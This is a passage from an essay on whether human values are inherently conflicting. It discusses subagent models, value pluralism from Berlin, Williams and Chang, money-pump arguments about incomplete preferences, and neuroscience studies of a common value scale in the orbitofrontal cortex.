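Another version of the argument gives culture a larger role. On this account, people learn some behaviour directly from bodily rewards such as food and warmth. This learning is model-free, meaning that the brain relies on a stored record of how well past actions turned out instead of working out the consequences each time. But people learn what loyalty or justice is much as they learn what a chair is, by hearing others talk. Because parents and friends praise loyalty and condemn betrayal, people come to attach good and bad feelings to these concepts and to care about them for their own sake.

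Once people are fed and safe, on this account, bodily rewards give them little guidance about what to do next. People then rely on ideas about what someone in their position should do, and they often learn more than one answer from their culture. For example, nobody designed the ideals of the devoted mother and the committed professional to be compatible. Critics object that innate rewards continue to guide people even then, because a well-fed person still craves status. The account's proponent accepts that this craving persists, but replies that people have to learn from their culture what brings status, so the same craving may drive one person to make money and another to give it away.

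Learning by association can itself create contradictions. If people on the radio keep mentioning two policies together, a listener who already likes one may start to like the other, even if they are unrelated. She may then support two policies that undermine each other. Habits of thought can also outlast the beliefs behind them. Someone who has stopped believing that rest is laziness may still feel guilty on a free afternoon.

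The account is also the main source for the premise that the brain has no protected store of values. Every part of the system that produces values keeps learning, so a conversation, a new group of friends or a book can change what a person cares about. This explains why values change over time, but such change is not incoherence. The premise may even favour people who hope to reform their values. If the brain kept contradictory values fixed in a protected store, a person would be stuck with them, but because the system keeps learning, her values can still change.

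The boldest claim in this account is that we have no more reason to expect value concepts to be mathematically coherent than to expect it of the concept of a chair. It implies that philosophers who look for a coherent system behind people's moral judgements will fail, just as linguists would fail looking for a simple formal grammar that explains every quirk of a language.

The comparison with chairs is weaker than it looks, because the concept of a chair is vague rather than contradictory. People may be unsure whether a beanbag is a chair, but they do not usually insist that it both is and isn't one. When something depends on the answer, as it might in a fire regulation, they can agree on a definition. People can make vague values more precise in the same way. If the parent has never decided how high a fever must be before she stays home, she can pick a temperature. The comparison is a reason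 to expect untidy values, but not a reason to think that people who try to tidy them will fail.

### From conflicting parts to consistent choices

The premise that situations settle conflicts, with no common objective behind them, doesn't imply incoherence. An imaginary creature with four states and one response to each shows why.

| State | Response |
|---|---|
| Safe and fed | Play |
| Safe and hungry | Look for food |
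| In danger and fed | Run |
| In danger and hungry | Freeze |

This creature doesn't compare play with food on a shared scale or calculate which response would best help it survive, yet its choices never contradict one another. In each state, one could rank its actual response first and the others below it in any order. The creature would be incoherent if, in the same state, it chose play over food, food over sleep and sleep over play.

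This depends on treating "food when hungry" and "food when full" as different options. The split passes Gustafsson's test, because a rational person may care about the difference.

The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, agree about cases of this kind, although they deny that people have any universal scale of value. They see no mystery in someone who picks sorbet when she is thirsty and fries when she is hungry. In their view, trouble arises when several values are relevant to the same choice. They imagine a university that must hire one of two people.

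| Candidate | Research (citation index) | Teaching (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 7 |

Without a common scale, the selectors cannot say whether a lead of 22 in research outweighs a lead of 3 in teaching. Walasek and Brown think the selectors can either let one value decide or count the number of values on which each candidate wins. Counting wins led the parent in a circle among three jobs. Walasek and Brown conclude that some inconsistency is unavoidable, based on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow that places the same kind of limit on combining rankings as Steedman and Krause's result.

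Under the theorem, however, a selector can still be consistent if she always puts research first and considers teaching only to break ties. She will sometimes hire a terrible teacher for one more point on the citation index, which most people would find unacceptable. So inconsistency is unavoidable only for people who want several values to substantially influence their choices and who have only rankings to go on. Whether people lack a common scale is a question for neuroscience as well as psychology. Walasek and Brown add that there is little evidence that incoherence makes people poorer, sicker or less happy. If it doesn't, people have little incentive in everyday life to get rid of it.

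### Eric and his protectors

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), Kaj Sotala asks how a mind made of disagreeing parts could behave sensibly. He calls the parts subagents, meaning processes with their own goals and influence on action. One subagent plans by looking for the best thing to do. Others, called protectors, override the plan when it seems to lead towards something that was once disastrous. Sotala takes the idea of protectors from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy.

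His main example is an imaginary man called Eric. As a child, Eric learns that it is unsafe to disagree with people, so he develops a protector that makes him agree to whatever they ask. As an adult, he agrees to so much that he has no time for himself. Refusing still feels dangerous, so he develops a second protector, which makes him avoid situations where people might ask him for things. This helps, but he can't avoid everyone. Eventually a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed. He still says yes and means it, but he now has an excuse when he fails to deliver, and people learn not to ask him for anything important.

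Eric's parts disagree, and he would probably say that he keeps acting against his own interests. Sotala argues that Eric's behaviour as a whole may still be coherent, because each layer deals with a problem that the previous one caused. He suggests that subagents in effect bid for different actions. The strength of a bid depends on how likely the subagent's prediction is and how much weight the mind gives to its concern, so the contest somewhat resembles an expected utility calculation.

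Suppose, using invented numbers, that a colleague asks Eric to help her move house on Saturday. If he refuses, he has a 90% chance of enjoying a free day worth 3 units, so the bid for refusing is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The bid for agreeing comes from a fear that refusing will bring a punishment, which would be 20 units bad. If the fear corresponds to a 20% chance of punishment, the bid is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and Eric agrees to help. Now suppose he revisits his childhood memories and realizes that his colleagues are nothing like his parents. Once the fear weakens to correspond to a 10% chance, the bid for agreeing falls to 2 and he refuses. Sotala thinks that people can revise protectors by revisiting memories in this way, and that several schools of therapy help them do so.

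In this version, Eric values the same things before and after he changes. He wants free time and wants to avoid punishment, but he was wrong about how likely the punishment was. Proponents of idealization expect better information to remove this sort of error, so the example supports their view at least as much as it supports the idea that conflict is built in.

Sotala's definition of coherence also makes it difficult to find anyone incoherent. He calls people coherent if they switch to a better strategy when they become aware of one. When someone does not switch, he explains that their mind as a whole was not convinced. But if whatever a person does counts as the judgement of their mind as a whole, no behaviour could show that they are incoherent. GARP avoids this problem because it checks whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, without assuming anything about what their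 mind as a whole has concluded.

Sotala's argument requires value conflict to be "built in" only in the sense that it is hard to change. He thinks people change when the new behaviour seems clearly better to most of the mind, when no powerful protective part blocks it, and when they have enough slack in their lives to try it out. People under constant stress may meet none of these conditions.

### Reforming values with the same brain

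Sotala's account of habits shows how, on this premise, the process that strengthens an unwanted habit can also strengthen its replacement. When he is bored he looks at his phone, and because he sometimes finds something interesting, the habit grows stronger. He believes he was better off when he let his mind wander. To change, he might spend a few weeks just noticing when he is about to reach for the phone, then try something else at those moments, such as smiling and paying attention to pleasant sensations in his body. If this feels better, he gradually learns to do it without effort.

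People have to reform themselves with the brains they have, but that doesn't make reform impossible. People who make mistakes in mental arithmetic can still do long division correctly by writing down each step and checking it. The constraint does help explain why reform is slow. Unhealthy food tastes good immediately and every time, while its harm is distant and known only from reading. Sotala also quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who thought it would be too dangerous for one part of the mind to control another directly.

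In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) gives another reason to expect difficulty. He argues that human values are "diasystemic", meaning that each one runs through many parts of the mind at once. A friendship includes a readiness to notice the friend in the street, memories, and skills that work best in the friend's company. These parts also maintain one another. Someone who has drifted away from a friend may see him across the road, remember an old joke and ring him that evening. Even a taste for blueberries involves learned skills in spotting and picking them.

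If values are spread out in this way, some conflicts between them would be hard to remove. Suppose the parent decides to care less about work. Her alertness to messages, her pride in finishing things and her habit of planning the week all belong partly to her value of work, but she also uses them when she looks after her child, so she can't remove that value and leave everything else as it was. Values that are spread out need not conflict, though, since a person can have two close friends and never have to choose between them.

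This comes close to the strongest sense of "built in", that people cannot remove a conflict without removing the values themselves. But Benson-Tilsen claims only that human values are like this at present. He asks whether a more cleanly organized mind could keep its values separate, and answers "Maybe!" He points out that somebody could write down that so-and-so is a good friend and trust the note later.

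Benson-Tilsen also describes a kind of value that does not pervade the mind in this way. People who value parliamentary government want a certain procedure to settle disputes, whatever the disputes are about. The parent could similarly agree with her partner that whoever has fewer meetings stays home with a sick child. She would still care about both work and her child, and both would still draw on her attention and memory, but her choices on sick days would follow a rule. He warns that such a procedure has to be adapted to new situations, or other values will take over. If the parent moves to a job with strict deadlines but no meetings, she will need to revise her rule.

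### A single reward function

Under a rival proposal, values come from a single reward function relevant to motivation, rather than from several different signals. This function scores every thought, and people think whichever thought scores highest. Someone who craves chocolate and also thinks she should leave it alone would have two thoughts competing for one kind of reward, rather than two value systems.

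If a woman thinks "I'll go to the gym so that I can get fit", the unpleasant effort might count for −2 and the attractive prospect of being fit for +3. The thought then scores +1 as soon as she has it, before she has exercised. If staying on the sofa scores +0.5, she goes to the gym. The function that assigns these scores can respond to food, rest, fair treatment and other people's good opinion, and still produce one total.

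If this is right, the first premise of the argument from machinery fails, at least as a claim about reward. But even a single reward function would not make people coherent. The same function can make someone enjoy planning to learn Swahili and dislike studying it. On Sunday she ranks study above idleness and plans to study the next day, but when Monday comes she ranks it below idleness, so she doesn't study.

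Supporters of the proposal add that people's wishes about their own desires tend to be simpler than the desires themselves. They suspect that these wishes come largely from a concern with status, while ordinary desires come from hunger, tiredness, sex and many other things. That would explain why people often want to be more consistent than they are. It would also mean that people's plans to change themselves reflect only part of what they care about.

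Neither side can therefore establish its conclusion by counting the signals that train the brain, because a single signal may still produce conflicting values and several signals may produce consistent ones.

### Unlikely or impossible?

Of these accounts, only the one that compares values to the concept of a chair includes the claim that the search for a coherent system must fail. That claim requires the strongest sense of "built in". One critic replied that there is merely no particular reason to expect the search to succeed, and that philosophers might get lucky. The account's proponent accepted the correction, saying that success was very unlikely but not logically impossible.

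Another participant in that discussion suggested that the chances of finding a coherent system of values depend on how much of her present behaviour a person requires the system to preserve, and how many separate values she allows it to contain. She has no hope of explaining everything she does by a single measure, but if she allows a dozen values and is willing to drop a few habits, she may find a coherent system that suits her. She may also find several, with no clear reason to prefer one of them.

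The best case for the strongest sense comes from the commenter on DragonGod's essay, who argued that people will never want to become maximizers of a single utility function in every part of life, because this would require changes to themselves that their existing preferences oppose. DragonGod raises the same point by asking whether the reader would take a pill that made her maximize one simple utility function. The parent would surely refuse a pill that left her caring only about the total welfare of children, since her own child would then matter to her no more than any other. But she might gladly take a pill that only removed the circularity in her preferences among three jobs.

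## The view that values conflict because there are several real goods

The parent may have a good reason for refusing to care only about the total welfare of children. Value pluralists hold that her own child, her work and the welfare of strangers matter in different ways, and that more of one does not make up for less of another. If they are right, even a being with a very different mind would have to give something up when these goods conflict.

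Almost everyone agrees that many kinds of thing are valuable. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that friendship and beauty were both valuable, but that they shared a single property, goodness, in varying amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value pluralism therefore classifies him as a monist about the foundations of value. Foundational pluralists deny that any single value underlies all the others.

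### Goods that cannot exist together

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin described how he came to this view in an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988. As a student he noticed that the great philosophers all assumed that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Then he read Machiavelli, who wanted to restore a state like ancient Rome and thought it would need bold, proud citizens. Machiavelli observed that people who practised Christian humility could not build such a state. He did not call either way of life mistaken, and he offered no higher rule for choosing between them. Berlin concluded that the last of the philosophers' assumptions was false.

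Berlin thought that values could clash within one person as well as between societies, and gave justice and mercy as an example. If a judge must sentence a woman who stole to pay for her son's medicine, the full sentence would be just and a light one would be merciful, but no sentence would be fully both. Berlin thought this conflict would remain even in a perfect world, because whatever agreed there would not be what people now mean by "justice" and "mercy". He called it a conceptual truth that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together". In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 lecture on political freedom, he wrote that even "wholly good and rational men" with perfectly clear ideas could not reach definite answers. More reflection would not help such people, because their reasoning would already be flawless.

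Berlin conflated two claims that need different support. In *Virtue and Practicality* (1980), he called it "an a priori proposition", one that people can know without observation, that nobody can have everything. That is true, but it applies equally to a miser who cares only about money and must choose between two investments. His more interesting claim, that certain goods exclude each other by their nature, has to be shown for each pair of goods. It is plausible for spontaneity and careful planning, another of Berlin's examples, because nobody can plan every minute of an afternoon and also spend it spontaneously, but not for the parent's work and her child, which conflict only because of a fever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin notes many ambiguities in his account of pluralism, and this seems to be one of them.

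Berlin thought people could soften conflicts between values by compromise, trading some liberty for some equality, with priorities that were "never final and absolute". He also thought societies should first of all avoid extreme suffering. He did not think that people with conflicting values must choose at random, or that anything anyone wants is a good. A judge who followed his advice might treat similar cases alike for thirty years, which would make her sentencing coherent even though her values conflicted.

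### What remains after the right choice

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), the philosopher Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires. If a traveller believes that her train leaves at nine and also that it leaves at ten, noticing the clash gives her a reason to doubt one of the beliefs, because they can't both be true and beliefs, as Williams put it in *Problems of the Self*, aim at truth. But if she wants to go to a concert and a dinner on the same evening, the clash gives her no reason to doubt that both are worth going to. If she goes to the concert, she may still be sorry to miss the dinner. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble the second case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that a rational person must think that conflicts of belief can be eliminated, but need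 not think the same of ethical conflicts.

Williams's main example was Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet a goddess is delaying on its way to Troy. A seer tells him that he must sacrifice his daughter. As commander he ought to further the expedition, and as a father he ought not to kill her. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, stresses that for Williams these duties are incompatible because of the facts, not because of logic. Agamemnon could fulfil both if the goddess left his fleet alone. Williams therefore claimed less than Berlin did, since he needed only the idea that a duty may keep some of its force after another duty has overridden it.

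This idea seems to lead to a contradiction. If Agamemnon ought to do each of two things, it seems to follow that he ought to do both, which he can't. Williams blocked this by denying that "he ought to do A" and "he ought to do B" together imply "he ought to do A and B". Beirlaen objects that people need that step in ordinary reasoning. Suppose the law says that Smith ought either to fight or to do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. He can conclude that he ought to do alternative service only if he may combine the two duties. Beirlaen proposes that people may combine duties whenever it is possible to fulfil both. Smith can then draw his conclusion, and Agamemnon avoids the contradiction.

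When one duty overrides another, the overridden duty may leave behind what philosophers call moral residue, which can be a feeling such as guilt or a further duty such as an apology. Some philosophers have used moral residue to argue that a person can be in the wrong whatever she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral dilemmas applies the argument to a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. On this argument, he will feel guilty whichever he chooses, and his guilt will be appropriate. Since guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he will have done wrong either way.

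Opponents deny that guilt is the right word. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain, but she has no reason to think she acted wrongly. The student may also have reason only for regret, and insisting on guilt assumes what the argument was meant to prove. People also feel guilt when they are blameless. The entry describes a careful driver who kills a boy when his sled skids under the car. Most people would understand the driver's guilt and find him strange if he felt none, but they would not conclude that he had done wrong. Fives (2024) adds that Williams needs a further step to explain why anybody should regret not acting on a defeated reason. If the parent had a slight reason to take the scenic road to work but took the motorway because she was late, she need not feel anything about it afterwards.

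These objections succeed against the claim that people sometimes cannot avoid doing wrong. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, suggests that people should deliberate as though they could always avoid it, whether or not they can. This is sensible advice for the parent, who might otherwise stop looking for a way to present from home.

Pluralists can argue from regret alone, without appealing to guilt. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* describes a mayor who decides it is best to build a highway through a forest. She is right, but she still regrets losing the forest. Nobody who takes £10 instead of £5 regrets the £5, because the £10 includes everything the £5 offered. If the highway and the forest differed only in how much of a single value they had, the mayor would have nothing to regret either. Pluralists conclude that the forest had a kind of value that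 the highway lacks.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka replied that one value is enough to explain regret. Someone who can give 5 units of pleasure to Ann or 10 to Ben, and chooses Ben, may reasonably regret that Ann got nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value pluralism answers that this isn't moral regret, because a monist who maximizes pleasure thinks that only the total matters morally. But the novel *Sophie's Choice* supports Hurka's side. A mother in a concentration camp must choose which of her two children will live. She loves both and owes them the same protection, so she isn't weighing different kinds of value, yet few choices could be worse. A person with a single value could therefore be torn, and regret alone is not good evidence that there are several values.

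### Would a mind without a human brain face the same conflicts?

Thomas Nagel gave a different reason for believing in several values. In *The Fragmentation of Value* (1977), he distinguished five kinds:

- obligations to particular people or institutions
- rights that everyone has
- utility, meaning the effects of an action on everybody's welfare
- the worth of achievements such as scientific discoveries or works of art, apart from their usefulness
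- commitment to one's own projects

The parent has promised her colleagues a presentation, owes care to her child, and wants to finish something she has worked on for a year. Nagel thought such claims differ because people can look at the world from several standpoints. They can see it as individuals with lives of their own, as members of families and institutions, or impartially, as though they were nobody in particular. He saw no reason to expect what matters from one standpoint to reduce to what matters from another.

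If Berlin and Nagel are right, these conflicts do not come from the wiring of the human brain. A mind made of any material would face the judge's problem if it cared about both justice and mercy, because a sentence can't be both full and light. But a mind with no relationships would have no promises to keep, and one that could not take up an impartial standpoint would not feel the claims of strangers, so neither would face a conflict between the two. Berlin said that values must lie "within the human horizon". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin*, he believed that only a few of people's basic concepts come from the way human minds have to work, and that culture supplies many of the rest.

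Pluralists and those who attribute the conflict to the brain may both be partly right. Evolution and upbringing may explain why the parent cares about her work and her child, while the child's fever and the limited hours in the day explain why she can't fully attend to both. Rewiring her brain would end the conflict only if it changed what she cared about.

### Does choosing well require one standard?

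Monists think pluralism leaves people without a way to choose. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that when moral rules conflict, people need a "common umpire" to decide between them. He thought that if each rule had independent authority, there would be no umpire, and people would probably favour whichever rule suited them. He proposed general happiness as the umpire. Henry Sidgwick added that common sense already relies on this standard. Most people think they should keep promises, but make exceptions when keeping one would do great harm. Sidgwick thought the effects on happiness explained where they drew the line.

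Mill also held that some pleasures are better in kind, so that no quantity of the lower could outweigh the higher. Monists can explain why some goods seem to outrank any amount of others, even though this sounds like pluralism, as long as the lesser goods become less valuable as they accumulate. Suppose the first doughnut adds 8 units of wellbeing, the second 4, the third 2, halving each time. The total never reaches 16, however many doughnuts someone eats, so if reading a great novel adds 16 units, no number of doughnuts is worth as much.

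Pluralists answer Mill by denying that people need a common standard to compare two things. Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value pluralism, calls the assumption that they need one "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". A town council may decide that a stone bridge is beautiful enough to justify its extra cost, without measuring beauty in money or measuring both by some third value. Nagel thought that when reasoning can take people no further, they can rely on judgement, the faculty that Aristotle called practical wisdom. The entry objects that this faculty seems mysterious. If a wise person sees which option contains more goodness, she is using a common standard, as monists claim, and if she sees something else, pluralists should explain what it is.

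Mill was right that a person who wants to act consistently needs some way to settle conflicts, but he asked for more than consistency requires. The council's choices are coherent if it always trades beauty against cost in the same way, even if no third good underlies both.

Williams (2009) raises another problem for a single standard in *The point of view of the universe*. He argues that Sidgwick's impartial theory separates the justification of people's attitudes from the attitudes themselves. A father visits his sick daughter because he loves her. On Sidgwick's theory, his love is justified because the world contains more happiness when fathers feel that way, but if he thought about it like this at her bedside, he would hardly be loving her. Modern utilitarians reply that their standard determines which actions are right, not how people should think while acting. This shows that utilitarians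 need not be cold, but the father still can't reflect fully on his reasons and keep feeling them in the same way.

### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

Pluralists disagree about whether people can always rank their options. The philosopher Ruth Chang separates two ideas that others often confuse. Two goods are incommensurable if no common unit measures both precisely, and incomparable if no comparison between them holds at all. Incommensurable goods can still be comparable. For example, nobody has a unit of kindness, but most people can say that one of their friends is kinder than another.

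The small-improvement argument is meant to show that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better. Suppose a graduate is choosing between a career in law and a career in music, and after long thought considers neither better than the other. The law firm then offers her £500 a year more. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the improved law career would now be better than music, but she still doesn't think it is. So the careers were not equal to begin with, and her preferences are incomplete.

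One could object that she just lacks information. If she can predict only within a wide margin how much she would enjoy either career, £500 will not settle the matter, even if one of them is better for her. Chang answers with cases in which ignorance is less likely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea might still not taste better than the coffee. She has tasted all three, so her judgment does not depend on any unknown fact about the future.

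Many philosophers would say that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be on a par, which she regards as a fourth way of comparing things, alongside better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems the more creative artist, but they don't seem equal either, because a slightly better Mozart would not clearly beat Michelangelo. She then imagines a terrible sculptor, whom Mozart obviously surpasses, improving in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no such step could turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since none of the three usual comparisons fits, she concludes that there must be a fourth.

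The argument resembles a familiar bad one about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn the heap into something else, yet after enough removals no heap is left. Chang replies that people treat borderline heaps as a matter for arbitrary decision but do not treat hard choices that way. John Broome and others think that "better than" is simply vague in these cases. The graduate can accept the small-improvement argument without deciding who is right, because on any of these accounts she lacks a ranking. But if her careers are on a par, she has still compared them, and Chang thinks she can then give herself a reason to choose one by committing herself to it.

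### Trading between unranked options

The money pump against circular preferences has a counterpart for incomplete ones. The graduate prefers the law career with the extra £500 (A+) to the same career without it (A), but does not rank the career in music (B) against either.

The graduate starts with an offer of A+. Someone proposes that she swap it for B, and she may accept because she does not think B is worse. The same person then proposes that she swap B for A, and she may accept again because she does not think A is worse than B. She now has A when she could have kept A+, so she is £500 a year poorer. Unlike someone with circular preferences, who wants to make each swap, the graduate is only permitted to make hers and could equally refuse. But unless her preferences require her to refuse, they allow her to end up with something she considers worse than what she had.

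She can protect herself by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already given up. She may still swap A+ for B, but when he offers her A, she keeps B because she has already given up A+, which is better than A. If she follows this rule, she always ends up with either A+ or B. She considers neither worse than the other, so she avoids the loss without having to decide whether law is better than music.

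Critics object that her choices now depend on the past. Imagine a second graduate with the same preferences who also holds B but never had a chance at A+. If someone offers both women A in exchange for B, the policy forbids the first to accept but allows the second to, even though both face the same possible outcomes. Gustafsson and other defenders of money-pump arguments hold that a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen.

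The objection has less force here than it has against a person with circular preferences. That person can stick to her plan only by refusing a swap she wants to make, whereas the graduate never has to act against a preference, because she does not rank A above B. Her policy only settles a choice that her preferences leave open, and people regularly settle such choices by what they have already done, as when someone finishes the novel she began last week instead of starting another that looks just as good. The policy does require her to keep track of what she has turned down. Over a long series of trades it may also make her behave as if she had a complete ranking, since after giving up A+ she will always choose B over A. A pluralist can accept that in order to act sensibly over time. The money pump gives people with incomplete preferences a reason to adopt such a policy, but it does not show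 that law must be better than music, worse than music or exactly as good.

### Is it a defect to be divided?

Someone could avoid every loss of this kind and still be at odds with herself. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this was bad for her. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) and *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he distinguished having conflicting desires from being divided about which of them to stand behind. A smoker who craves a cigarette but fully stands behind quitting is wholehearted, however strong the craving. A person is ambivalent, in Frankfurt's sense, if she stands behind two attitudes that oppose each other by their nature, not just because of circumstances. An example would be a woman who wants to love the father who abandoned her and also wants to be free of any love for him. The parent with the feverish child is not ambivalent in this sense, because her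 love of her work is not by its nature opposed to her love of her child.

Frankfurt compared ambivalence to believing a contradiction. Whether the daughter visits her father or stays away, she acts against something she herself stands for, either her wish to be free of him or her wish to love him. He thought nobody could want to be ambivalent for its own sake. But he did not think people could escape ambivalence simply by deciding to, since a decision does not make the other attitude go away.

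Patricia Marino disagrees in *Ambivalence, Valuational Inconsistency, and the Divided Self* (2011). She accepts that some of the things people value could not exist together in any possible world, but denies that valuing them is any more irrational or self-defeating than valuing things that happen to conflict. Suppose a woman wants her brother to win a chess match and also wants his opponent, her oldest friend, to win it. No possible world would give her both. Suppose instead that they are playing different people in different towns at the same time, and she wants to watch both matches. A different timetable would let her, but as things are she will miss one. In each case she cares about two people and gets half of what she wants. It is hard to see why the first case should count as a failure of reason if the second does not.

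Marino's argument undermines the comparison with contradictory beliefs, as Williams's did. Somebody who finds that two of her beliefs contradict each other has learned that one is false, but the woman at the chess match has not learned that her brother or her friend is unworthy of her support. Williams also suggested in *Ethical Consistency* that what people feel has a good deal to do with whether they are admirable. If the woman stopped caring about her friend as soon as the match began, she would be more wholehearted, but few people would think better of her.

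Frankfurt's worry fits the daughter better, because her conflicting desires may affect what she does. She may keep booking and cancelling trains to see her father, spending the price of several tickets without either seeing him or putting him out of her mind. That would be a good reason to settle on some course. But she could settle on visiting him once a year and refusing his calls in between, which would end the cancelled trips without requiring her to give up either desire.

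## Whether the brain compares all values on one scale

According to the common-currency hypothesis, when a person chooses between two things she cares about, her brain compares them by first converting them to a single scale of value, much as a shop prices both bread and soap. Neuroscientists use "value" here to mean how much an option is worth to someone when she chooses. The scale would have to cover things as different as a glass of juice, an afternoon with a child and a successful presentation.

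If the brain gave each option a fixed value on a single scale, its preferences could not form a circle, so such a scale would give coherent choice a physical basis. The absence of a scale would support the view that conflict is built into the brain, but would not prove it, because the imaginary creature that played, ate, ran or froze according to its state was consistent without one. Having a scale would not guarantee coherence either. A person could still contradict herself if the scale's readings were unreliable or if the scale changed from one choice to the next, and even with a perfectly reliable scale she would still have value conflicts.

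Consistent choices do not prove that the brain uses a single scale either. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) recall the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with a billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he understood the geometry, although he may not. People could likewise choose as if they compared all values on one scale without doing so, and neuroscientists have to look inside the brain to find out.

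### Monkeys choosing between juices

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The monkeys' choices revealed an exchange rate between the juices. In one case a drop of juice A was worth 4.1 drops of juice B, so the monkey would usually take one drop of A over three of B, but five of B over one of A. This rate puts all the offers in the same units, drops of B, so a monkey that takes one drop of A has chosen something worth 4.1, and a monkey that takes ten drops of B has chosen something worth 10.

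Of the 931 neurons, 505 (54%) fired differently depending on what was on offer. Some responded to the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey chose it. Others responded to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and a third group responded to that juice's taste. Fewer than 5% responded to the position of the offers or to the monkey's movement, so the signals were not just preparation for movement.

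These neurons could still produce circular choices if each juice's signal depended on what else was available. Harvard's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon. If her neurons respond to steak in the same way whether the alternative is lobster or salmon, each dish has one fixed value, and she will also prefer lobster to salmon. In a second study, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported neurons in monkeys whose response to one option did not depend on the alternative.

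Brain scans suggest that people have something similar for a wider range of goods. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Levy and Glimcher (2011) reasoned that the circuits for different kinds of reward must converge somewhere if people can choose between them, and they looked for that place by having hungry and thirsty people make risky choices. In *The root of all value* (2012), they concluded from a meta-analysis that the main area with a common scale is part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. According to the review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Chib and colleagues found one region there whose activity tracked what people were willing to pay for goods as different as snacks and trinkets.

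Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, asked people to choose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw on a screen or heard described. A computer program trained on brain activity during the lotteries people saw could estimate how much they valued the lotteries they heard, and vice versa. This is good evidence that the brain's value signal does not depend on how the information arrives. But a scanner averages the activity of very many neurons. If some neurons responded only to money and others beside them only to food, the scan could show one signal where there were two.

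Recordings and scans also do not show whether people need these signals to choose. Camille and colleagues (2011) gave a GARP test to people with damage to the ventromedial part of the frontal lobes and found that they were more likely than others to make choices that no single ranking could produce. The finding links the area directly to coherence, because the test measures consistency. But it does not show that the area holds a scale, because someone who kept forgetting how much she liked each item would also fail the test.

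Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex gives more specific evidence. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that when monkeys chose between juices, a weak electric current in this area disrupted their comparison of the offers without changing how much they valued each one. The current should not have had this effect if the area only registered choices already made elsewhere in the brain.

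### Choosing without working out what things are worth

Hayden and Niv accept that brains can compute worth when they need to, but doubt that they usually do. They point out that in the first study to find these neurons, by Tremblay and Schultz in 1999, the neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think that most later studies show this dependence on the alternative, despite Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's second study. For example, when monkeys see two offers one after the other, the response to the second follows the difference between them, which looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one.

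Another problem is that some neurons in the area fire more for better options, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. Hayden and Niv suggest that the neurons may only signal which option is which. Three juices can be put in six orders, so if each neuron responded arbitrarily to each juice, about one in six would match the correct ranking by chance and another one in six would match its reverse. Chance is a weaker explanation when the neurons respond to the quantities on offer as well as the kind of juice, as they did in Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's first study.

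Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal could strengthen each action when it turns out better than expected and weaken it when it turns out worse, until it always chose the third. Its tendencies to choose the four actions would then be 0, 0, 1 and 0. These would lead it to the largest reward, but they wouldn't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

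Choices based on such tendencies can go wrong. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), which Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one. Suppose the first wins 50p a quarter of the time and the second loses 50p a quarter of the time. The first gains 12.5p on average and the second loses 12.5p, yet people tended to choose the second. They had learned to pick it in its old pair and kept doing so in the new one. This mistake is evidence against a single scale that people consult every time they choose. It is also easy to correct, since anyone who knew the odds would surely take the gain.

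People often seem to do without a scale when they think carefully, too. In experiments where people choose what information to look at, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving on to the next. Someone renting a flat, for example, might compare every flat on rent and then on size, rather than give each flat an overall score. If they then choose the flat that wins on the most features, they are using the same rule that gave the parent circular preferences among three jobs.

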